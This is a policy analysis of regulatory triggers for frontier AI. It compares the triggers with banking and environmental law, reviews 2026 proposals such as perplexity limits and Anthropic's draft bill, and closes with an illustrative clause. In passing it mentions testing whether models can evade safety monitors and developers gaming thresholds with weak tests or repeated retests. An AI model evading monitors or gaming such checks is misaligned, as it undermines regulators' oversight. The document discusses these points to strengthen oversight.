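The Basel Committee's guide for the countercyclical capital buffer ties the buffer to the gap between a country's ratio of lending to GDP and that ratio's long-term trend. There is no buffer when the gap is below 2 percentage points. The buffer then rises evenly to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points and stays there for larger gaps. If lending is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25%. An error of one point in the gap changes the buffer by only about 0.3 percentage points, whereas with a single threshold the same error could switch the whole requirement on or off.

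There is good evidence that the credit gap works as an early warning. In a 2011 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Mathias Drehmann and two colleagues compared many indicators across 36 countries and found that the credit gap was the best guide to when banks should build up capital. Market signals, such as the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, were better guides to when banks should be allowed to use that capital.

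The same year, Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, economists at the Federal Reserve, objected that officials can't know the trend in real time. They compared the American credit gap as officials would have calculated it at each date with the gap calculated later from more data. The revisions were as large as the gap itself and came mainly from changes in the estimated trend, not from corrections to the lending figures. Drehmann and others replied that the real-time gap only has to predict crises, and that it does so well even if later data produce a different trend. That is a good answer for banks, because researchers can check it against dozens of past crises, but there is no such record for AI.

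A long boom also raises the trend, so the gap can close while the debts remain. The Bank of England now aims for a buffer of about 2% in ordinary times, partly so that it doesn't have to recognise a boom early. A trend-based trigger for AI would have the same weakness as the gap. If the best models gain 14 points a year and the trend is the same, the gap is zero however capable the models become. Such a trigger could detect a sudden jump, but it would miss a danger that came from steady progress.

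### A ladder of duties

American law deals with weakening banks in steps. Congress introduced "prompt corrective action" in 1991, after officials had let many insolvent savings banks stay open and lose more money. As a bank's capital falls, the law places more duties on the bank and gives its regulator less freedom to wait. The table leaves out other capital ratios that the law also uses.

| Category | Capital | Main consequences |
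|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | At least 10% of risk-weighted assets | None |
| Adequately capitalized | At least 8% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days; limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Regulator must also take stronger steps, such as making it raise capital or replace managers |
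| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulator normally has to close it or take control within 90 days |

A ladder of escalating steps suits gradual change because the regulator doesn't have to identify the day on which a bank became dangerous. The early steps are mild, so taking one by mistake does little harm. The bank can also see what will happen if its capital keeps falling.

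Prompt corrective action did much less than Congress had hoped in the 2008 crisis. GAO reported in 2011 that every bank that failed after going through the process because of falling capital had cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, the losses were about as large as at failed banks that had never gone through it. Capital is a late measure of trouble, because a bank's accounts may not show a bad loan until long after the borrower gets into difficulty. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized shortly before it collapsed. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding an earlier trigger.

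Test results for AI models can also be out of date. If a model's score rises steadily, a ladder works only if its steps are far enough apart:

distance between steps ≥ growth per year × (age of the results + time to comply)

For example, if models gain 14 points a year, the results are two months old and a duty takes four months to carry out, the steps should be at least 7 points apart (14 points a year × 0.5 years). With steps only 3 points apart, the developer would pass two more before finishing the work for the first.

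### Adding up small changes

The Clean Air Act requires a permit for a major change to a large plant, such as one that adds at least 40 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. To decide whether a change is major, the owner adds the project's increase to the plant's other increases and decreases over roughly the previous five years. Suppose a project adds 45 tons, an earlier project added 10, and closing an old boiler removed 20. The net increase is 35 tons, so the project is not a major change.

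This calculation mostly helps owners avoid permits, rather than protecting against small steps. An owner has to do it only if the new project is significant by itself. Five separate projects of 30 tons each would add 150 tons, but the owner would never have to add them up unless officials showed that they were really one project. Under a policy that took effect in 2018, EPA presumes that projects at least three years apart are separate.

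Congress wrote a stricter rule for areas with serious smog. An increase in certain pollutants counts as minor only if the plant's net increases over five consecutive years, including the new one, total no more than 25 tons. This rule is the better model for AI because the owner has to add up even the smallest projects.

The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with the same problem in cases about environmental impact assessments. In 2004 it ruled against Spain, which had not assessed the effects of about 13 kilometres of new railway on the line between Valencia and Tarragona. The court reasoned that a country could otherwise avoid assessing a long railway by dividing it into short sections. In 1999 it had ruled against Ireland for exempting projects below certain sizes without considering their combined effect. Ireland had never required an assessment for peat extraction, although many small operations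 had together destroyed valuable bogs. The state had to consider the total because no single peat cutter could have assessed it.

A law could treat model updates the way the smog rule treats emissions. In this invented example, the developer must run a full set of safety tests once a model's score has risen 5 points since the last full set.

| Update | Change in score | Total since last full test | Full test required? |
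|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 2 | +2.0 | 3.5 | No |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3.0 | No |
| 4 | +1.2 | 4.2 | No |
| 5 | +1.4 | 5.6 | Yes, and the total returns to zero |
| 6 | +1.8 | 1.8 | No |

A rule applied to each update separately would never have required a test, because no update added more than 2 points. For small comparisons, the developer needs only to run a short test on the current version and the last fully tested one, and compare the results.

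Drafters would have to decide whether a decrease should offset increases. The Clean Air Act gives credit for a reduction only if the owner can't simply reverse it. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't get credit for adding a filter that users can remove. The law should also keep separate totals for separate dangers, or a loss in a harmless subject could cancel out a gain in biology.

### Checkpoints agreed in advance

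Some environmental managers agree in advance what they will measure, when they will review the results and how they will respond. This is part of adaptive management, in which managers treat a policy as an experiment and revise it as they learn.

One well-documented case is Glen Canyon Dam, upstream of the Grand Canyon, which traps sand that used to build beaches along the Colorado River. A smaller river, the Paria, still brings sand into the Colorado below the dam, mostly during summer storms, and a controlled flood can lift that sand onto the banks. But a flood at the wrong time washes away more sand than it deposits. Under a protocol that the US Interior Department adopted in 2012, officials add up the incoming sand in two periods each year. If a computer model shows enough sand, they can release a flood lasting up to 96 hours.

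Officials had released three such floods in the 16 years before the protocol, each after its own lengthy decision. They released five in the next seven years. After the first floods, scientists at the US Geological Survey found that sandbars had grown at more than half of the sites they monitored, although many eroded again within months.

The protocol made it easier to order a flood but did not require one. In autumn 2021 enough sand had arrived, but the department decided against a flood because the reservoir behind the dam was very low. An AI law could make a checkpoint harder to ignore by requiring officials to publish their reasons whenever they don't act on a result.

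### Retesting AI models

AI companies have already combined calendar dates with measured gains in their voluntary safety frameworks. Early versions of these frameworks used effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, the same number of operations counts double. The last column shows how long each increase would take if it came only from better algorithms, at the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated.

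| Framework | Test again when effective compute has grown | Or after | Time at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Twofold | No set period | Under 5 months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work | About 9 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold | Three months of fine-tuning progress | 12 months |

The time limits matter because much of the improvement after release takes very little computation. A developer could fine-tune a model every week for a year without doubling its effective compute, yet Google DeepMind's schedule would still require about four rounds of tests. A calendar rule also needs no agreement on how to measure progress. It will lead to some pointless tests of models that have barely changed, so the routine tests should be cheap, followed by more expensive ones if the results have changed.

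The same idea can keep a compute threshold up to date. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. If a capability that used to take 10^26 operations now takes 4 × 10^25, the threshold would fall to 4 × 10^25. They would measure performance with a broad set of tests, because a test for one danger can miss others, and add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. But the threshold would fall only after somebody had trained the more efficient model and reported it.

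Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation and steps the company would take voluntarily. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. This gives staff time to notice problems before the model affects later ones. The waiting period works best when models arrive one at a time. If a model changes every week, the company has to decide which versions count as new, and a law with the same rule would need a fixed baseline like the one in the table of updates.

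### The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth

A law could also limit how fast models improve. This is part of a wider debate about "pacing the frontier", which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed. The SAFE AI Act is the first American bill to address this directly, according to Hashim and colleagues. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November. The bill's full name is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

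Under the discussion draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs is easier to check, but it doesn't account for better algorithms. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a company that used the same amount of computing power each year would still increase its effective compute 36-fold in two years.

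A limit on capabilities requires a way to measure them. The best-known candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. A regulator could use that history to set a limit or to notice when progress speeds up.

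The index measures progress much better over a year than over a month. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a 90% confidence interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is almost 7 points wide, or about half a year of progress at the recent rate. If a law allowed a gain of 3.5 points a quarter, a company could often dispute whether it had exceeded the limit. Some of the uncertainty is common to all models and cancels out when testers compare two of them, which makes the problem a little smaller.

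Changes in the trend also take time to detect. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score had sped up by about 90% in April 2024, but its analysis included models from as late as November 2025. A trigger that waited for such clear evidence could start more than a year after the change. Edge and Meisenzahl made the same objection to the credit gap.

A statute would also have to specify which version of the index it uses. Epoch AI once put yearly improvement at about 0.6 units on a version with a different scale. Even on a fixed scale, equal gains may not be equally dangerous. A gain from 150 to 155 might only improve a model's essays, while the next 5 points allow it to hack into a bank.

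A growth limit can favor the leading company if it compares each company's new model with that company's last one. Under a 14-point limit, a company whose last model scored 130 could not release one that matches a leader at 150, but the leader could go from 150 to 160. A law meant to control new and unfamiliar abilities should instead measure growth from the best existing model, so that companies further behind can catch up.

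Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. At the recent rate, the best score would rise 21 points in that time, twice the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini and its much stronger o3. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but those orders are for a recognised danger, not slow growth.

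### OpenAI's limits based on perplexity

OpenAI proposed a different scale in November 2026, based on a model's loss in pretraining. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. The average over many tokens is the pretraining loss, and

perplexity = e^loss

If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.90 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5. At a loss of 0.69 the perplexity is 2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

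OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and argued for perplexity as a shared measure. He wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing them would help competitors, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning.

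A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that developers would need adequate safeguards before each step up. This resembles the ladder for banks, except that a developer may not move to the next step until the safeguards are in place. It is only a proposal for voluntary agreement, and no law uses perplexity as a trigger.

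Perplexity has advantages over training compute as a trigger. A more efficient training method lowers a model's perplexity even if compute stays the same, so a limit on perplexity could cover the efficient model in case A. Developers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining, long before they could run a useful test of hacking ability. Perplexity also falls gradually, so they can usually tell when a model is approaching the limit.

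However, the measure can't be compared directly between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes its loss per token lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company's model splits a text into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another's splits it into 1,700 tokens with an average loss of 0.70. The second model predicts the text slightly worse, with a total loss of 1,190 against 1,170, even though its loss per token is much lower. Regulators could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, and by giving every developer the same secret text.

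Leaving out later training is a more serious flaw. Kaplan replied on December 4 that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports his figures for OpenAI's models, with ability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
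| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A regulator can therefore expect at least a certain level of ability from a model with a low loss, but can't conclude that a model with a high loss is weak.

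A perplexity trigger could have missed much of the gradual progress in OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress in between came from later training and reasoning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.90 to 0.69 would take more than nine years at the old rate but about 16 months at the new one.

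A trigger based on departures from trend would have caught this acceleration, though the evidence for the exact change is limited. OpenAI published figures for only 13 models and measured them on text from its own code. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may come from OpenAI's measurement method. Mowshowitz doubts this but acknowledges that the amount of test text was small.

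Developers could also get around a limit on loss. A company could leave most computer code out of pretraining and teach it to the model afterwards, which would raise the pretrained model's loss on code without making the finished model much weaker. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies toward smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on finished models would let companies keep discovering better algorithms. If the limit later ended, or another country stole the methods, progress could jump.

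According to Faisal, Kaplan would combine a score for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working at the companies would verify the figures. This combination seems a better basis for a law than loss alone, because it covers all of the training and directly covers two of the main dangers. Loss would still be useful as an early warning because it is available before the other results.

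### Rules for leaving

A company or model that stays close to a threshold can repeatedly move in and out of a law's scope. Suppose a law applies to models that score 150 or higher on a test, and a model's true score is exactly 150. If random error is equally likely to raise or lower each result, about half of all tests will put the model below the threshold. A company could repeat the test until it got a low score and then drop its precautions.

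Setting a lower threshold for leaving than for entering largely prevents this. If the duties start at 150 and end only below 145, a single test has less than a 1% chance of wrongly releasing this model. The law can also require the lower result to last. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, a large bank that has entered a size category generally leaves it only after its assets have been below the threshold in each of the last four quarters.

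Authorities normally give banks up to a year's notice of an increase in the countercyclical buffer, but a decrease takes effect at once, because banks need the capital when a crisis starts. AI duties should mostly work the other way. A developer whose model suddenly gains a dangerous ability should take precautions quickly, and should have to show over several months that the danger has gone before dropping them.

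Some duties shouldn't end just because a score falls. If a company replaces a dangerous model with a weaker one but keeps the old weights, somebody can still steal them. The duty to guard those weights should last until the company deletes them or shows that they are no longer dangerous.

### Small updates and shared improvements

These methods work well for case D, in which a known company improves a model by many small updates. The company has the earlier versions and the test results, so a regulator can measure the total change from a fixed baseline. A sensible rule would require a full test after a set gain in any dangerous ability, to catch fast progress, and after six months at the latest, to catch progress that the chosen measure misses. For a model that learns continuously while people use it, the company could save a copy on each test date and compare it with the previous copy.

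Such a rule depends on honest measurement, but a company could use a weak test to keep the total low. Regulators could choose some of the test dates themselves and occasionally repeat the company's comparison. They would need access to the old version, so the law should require the company to keep it.

Case C, in which many people improve an open-weight model in small steps, is much harder. Nobody has all the versions, and perhaps no contributor has added more than a point. The Irish peat case suggests that a public body should add up the changes. It could test the best freely available combination of model, fine-tuning and tools every six months, regardless of who made each part. It would then detect the gradual gain even if no individual had a duty to report it.

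The public body would have few good options if the result were alarming. It could warn hospitals and banks, ask websites to remove the most dangerous versions, and apply stricter rules to the next release, but it couldn't recall the copies. For that reason, the law should take later improvements into account before the original developer publishes the weights. Let S be the model's score at release, g the yearly gain that outsiders usually add, and T the number of years the developer has to look ahead. The developer could publish the weights without further review only if

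S + g × T < the dangerous level

Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders usually raise a model's score by 6 points a year after its release, the law allows for two years of such gains, and the dangerous level is 160. A model would then need to score below 148 at release. The public body's regular tests would show whether 6 points a year was right, and officials could change the 12-point margin for later models.

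## Combining several triggers in one law

Most frontier AI laws and bills already use more than one trigger. Drafters can join two tests with "or", so that meeting either is enough, or with "and", so that the duty applies only to someone who meets both. This choice greatly affects who is wrongly covered or wrongly exempted.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly covers 10% of harmless ones. A second test misses 20% and wrongly covers 5%. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the results are:

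| | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 30% | 10% |
| Second test alone | 20% | 5% |
| Joined by "or" | 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% | 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5% |
| Joined by "and" | 1 − (0.70 × 0.80) = 44% | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% |

With "or", a dangerous model escapes only if both tests miss it. With "and", it escapes if either test does.

Among 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous, a law that joins its triggers with "or" would wrongly cover about 144 harmless models and miss fewer than one dangerous model on average. A law that joins them with "and" would wrongly cover about 5 harmless models and miss between four and five dangerous ones. Choosing "or" therefore adds about 139 false alarms and avoids 3.8 misses, which is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 36 times as much harm as a false alarm. This condition is easily met if the law requires only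 a short notice, but much less clearly met if it imposes a ban.

### Tests that miss the same models

In practice, the tests a law might combine are correlated. A model's training compute rises with its number of parameters, so adding a parameter count to a compute threshold mostly measures the same thing twice. *Legal Considerations* calls such measures partially redundant, though still useful as backups. Cost, research spending and revenue also tend to rise with compute. A start-up that distils a capable model for $50,000 falls below all of these thresholds.

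If the second test misses half of the dangerous models that the first one misses, instead of a fifth, a law that joins the tests with "or" misses 15% of dangerous models instead of 6%. A law that joins them with "and" misses 35% (30 + 20 − 15) instead of 44%.

A second trigger joined by "or" helps most when it fails for a different reason from the first. A compute threshold can miss a rich laboratory that trains efficiently, but a spending threshold covers it. Both can miss a distilled model. A catch-all duty might cover that model, because the duty depends on what the developer knows. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to focus on companies, but they also keep a smaller role for rules about models and uses.

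President Biden's 2023 order joined two triggers with "or". Its temporary definition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23. The second threshold was a thousand times lower, but it applied to so few models that it probably added few false alarms.

### SB 1047's two definitions

California's vetoed SB 1047 first joined its triggers with "or" and, a few months later, with "and". The May 2024 version covered a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train or could be expected to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

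A leading model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would probably have met the May definition but not the final one. So would a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million, once chips had become cheap enough to make that possible. *Legal Considerations* explains that the May definition reduced the risk of missing efficient models, and the final one the risk of covering cheap ones.

The cost condition would also have raised the effective compute threshold as computing prices fell. If the price of 10^26 operations had dropped to $25 million, a model would have needed 4 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million, even as better algorithms were making dangerous capability possible with less compute.

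Early versions of SB 1047 also limited false alarms in another way. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" if it determined that its model could not cause massive harm. It had to send its reasoning to a new state office. This works much like adding "and the model is dangerous" to the definition, except that the developer has to argue that its model is harmless. If nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, the duty still applies. The EU's rebuttable presumption uses the same logic. The exemption seems a better way to spare harmless models than a cost condition because it depends on what the model can do, although an official should check the developer's reasoning.

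### Anthropic's draft bill and the dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in Anthropic's policy framework from June, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) covers developers whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

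David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the compute threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30 he argued that the costs would fall more heavily on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. According to the same article, 10^25 FLOPs is about one-hundredth of the compute used for leading models.

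Sacks would have a strong case against a law that used 10^25 FLOP alone. An H100 chip that is busy a third of the time needs about 8.3 million hours for that many operations. At an assumed $2 an hour, the run costs about $17 million, which many start-ups could raise. But such a start-up usually has far less than $500 million in AI revenue and far less than $1 billion in research spending, so the framework would not cover it. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the rules as aimed at the top of the industry. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) counts five companies that qualify today: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

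As training gets cheaper, the compute condition will exclude fewer companies, and a large software firm with plenty of AI revenue could eventually qualify by training one fairly ordinary model. A growing company would also take on all the duties at once when it met the criteria, including a safety framework, six-monthly risk reports and an independent evaluator. The framework proposes a yearly review of the criteria, which could deal with both problems.

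Raising the figure to 10^26 would be a poor solution. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The factor of 100 therefore doesn't hold for every leading model. The size conditions already protect start-ups, but they also exempt case B, the capable model from an unknown company. Requiring either revenue or spending at least covers a rich laboratory with no sales. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required both for its stricter tier, which left such a laboratory out.

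### Notice, then tests, then restrictions

A law can attach different duties to different triggers. It can use a broad, easily checked trigger to require a notice, use the notice and a short test to choose models for closer scrutiny, and restrict a model only after an individual decision. Suppose 2,000 new models appear in a year and 20 are dangerous. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Stage | Dangerous models left | Harmless models left | Share that is dangerous |
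|---|---|---|---|
| All new models | 20 | 1,980 | 1% |
| After the notice trigger | 18 | 198 | 8% |
| After full testing | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| After an individual decision | 15 | 1 | 94% |

If the law restricted every model that met the first trigger, it would hold back 198 harmless models to stop 18 dangerous ones. In this sequence, the developers of those 198 models fill in a form and run some tests, and only one of the models is wrongly restricted. The duties become heavier as officials become more certain that a model is dangerous.

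An earlier proposal from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also worked in steps. Mowshowitz describes its four levels of concern in *RTFB*. Systems at the lowest level faced no requirements, those at the second needed monthly checks for capability gains, and those at the third needed permits. The fourth level added more precautions.

A sequence has the same weakness as "and", because a dangerous model has to trigger every stage before officials can restrict it. The two models in the table that did not set off the notice trigger would never reach the full test. Later stages therefore need triggers that work without the earlier ones. A break-in, for example, should lead to a full test even if the developer never had to file a notice.

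Under Anthropic's draft bill, blocking a model takes several steps. Independent evaluators assess the developer and its models. If they find a catastrophic risk, they have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which then has to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model. According to Huxiu, the danger has to be foreseeable and imminent, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Suppose a justified block had a 90% chance of clearing each of five stages: the evaluator, the department, the imminence test, the damage test and the judge. If the errors were independent, the law would block only about 59% of the models it should (0.9^5).

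Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objects that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the earlier formula's terms, the judge must weigh the burden of a false alarm (F), while the harm from a miss (M) appears only as a minimum that the department must prove.

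Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used", and said it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds, which the drafters had taken from California law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and argues that officials should be able to take a model down first and debate the decision afterwards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on October 20 that the company would revise the draft.

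Anthropic's framework contains a better answer to Mowshowitz than the draft does. One of its options would allow a provisional block when a catastrophe is imminent. The block would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Test results go out of date, so a law that relied on one test before release could leave a model approved long after its developer had substantially changed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an assumption stops being true. It also recommends combining periodic deep assessments with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and with automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

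### The triggers side by side

No single trigger copes well with both unknown developers and gradual change, so a sequence needs several kinds.

| Trigger | Developer unknown to the regulator | Capability rises gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly works: a developer can count its own operations, but a distilled model falls below the line | Poor: efficiency improves, and small updates add little compute |
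| Capability evaluation | Poor before release: somebody has to know which model to test | Good if testers compare with a fixed baseline, poor if they compare with the last version |
| Incident | Partly works: a victim may raise the alarm without knowing whose model it was | Poor: there may be no incident until the harm is serious |
| Developer's size or spending | Poor for small companies, better for rich ones whose investors and suppliers know them | Good for one company's updates, poor for changes by many people |
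| Designation | Poor: officials need a name | Partly works: officials can act at any time, but nothing tells them when |
| Registration | Good if it covers small developers and buyers check for it | Depends on which changes make a model "new" |
| Catch-all duty | Partly works: it applies without any contact, but the developer has to know of the danger | Poor: many ordinary changes can add up without anyone knowing |
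| Reports from cloud and chip suppliers | Good for large purchases, poor for cheap distillation | Poor: they show computing power, not capability |
| Total change since the last full test, or a fixed test date | Poor: someone has to keep the old version and the results | Good: small steps add up |

Triggers that apply without an official first choosing a target are mostly the useful ones for unknown developers, while triggers that measure a running total or follow a calendar are useful for gradual change. Designation has neither feature, but it suits the last stage, when officials already know which model worries them.

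### An illustrative clause

The following clause is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The screening test gives a separate score for each listed danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

> (1) *Notice.* A developer must send the agency a two-page notice and the result of the agency's short screening test before it releases a general-purpose model or uses it extensively inside the company, if
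>
> (a) it used more than 10^24 FLOP to train the model, including later training;
>
> (b) it and its affiliates spent more than $1 billion on AI research in the last calendar year; or
>
> (c) it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the model could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.
>
> The developer must repeat the screening test every month while it keeps changing the model. The agency must run the test free for small developers.
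>
> (2) *Full test.* The developer must arrange an independent full test when any score first reaches 100. It must repeat the full test whenever a score has risen 5 points since the last full test, and at least every six months. These duties end once every score has stayed below 95 for six months. Any developer, whether or not subsection (1) applies to it, must also arrange a full test if its model enters an outside system without permission, or if the agency requests one in writing, with reasons.
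>
> (3) *Restriction.* If a full test or other evidence shows a substantial risk of mass casualties, the agency may order a named developer or hosting website to suspend a model or add safeguards. The agency must publish its reasons. The order takes effect at once and ends after 14 days unless a court, after hearing both sides, extends it.
>
> (4) *Open weights.* A developer that plans to publish a model's weights must add two years of expected improvement by others to each screening score. The agency must estimate that improvement by testing the best freely available models and tools every six months.
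>
> (5) *Revision.* The agency must review every number and test in this section each year, and may raise, lower or replace them.

The compute threshold in (1)(a) is a tenth of the one Sacks objected to, and start-ups would certainly cross it. At the same assumed chip price, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.7 million. A company that can afford that can manage a two-page filing, and it wouldn't need an independent evaluator unless its model scored high or caused trouble. A large company would have to file for every small model it releases, which would be tedious, because (1)(b) has no minimum for the model. Subsection (5) expressly lets the agency replace a measure as well as change a number, although a court might still find that power too broad.

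### The four cases under the clause

Case A is a known company whose leading model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than the usual American threshold. That is 30 times the notice line of 10^24 FLOP, and the model's scores would then lead to a full test. If compute efficiency improves sixfold a year, an equally capable model will fall below the notice line in about 23 months. A leading company would probably still have to file then because of its spending, even if the agency had neglected its yearly reviews.

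The clause also covers case D, in which a known company makes many small updates. Suppose a model scores 98 and gains half a point every two weeks. It reaches 100 after eight weeks, and the next monthly screening leads to a full test. A second full test follows about five months later, when the model has gained another 5 points. A screening error of a point or two would move a test by a month or so. This does little harm because the error doesn't restrict anything by itself.

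The outcome in case B depends on how the unknown company built its model. If it used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it has to file, and its cloud provider could report the company to the agency if another law required such reports. If it distilled the model with 10^21 FLOP, only the catch-all duty in (1)(c) might apply, and a company that has never tested its model may not know the model is dangerous. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^21 FLOP would also cover ordinary fine-tuning by thousands of small developers, most of it harmless. The agency could still demand a full test as soon as a customer, an employee or a victim told it about the company.

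In case C, many people improve an open-weight model in small steps. The original developer must file, and must allow for two years of improvement by others. If outsiders usually add 6 points a year, a model that scores 90 counts as 102 and needs a full test before its developer publishes the weights. Most later contributors have no duties, so the agency relies on its own six-monthly tests to detect what they have built together. If the agency finds a serious danger, it can order a website to remove the model, but copies on private machines will keep working.
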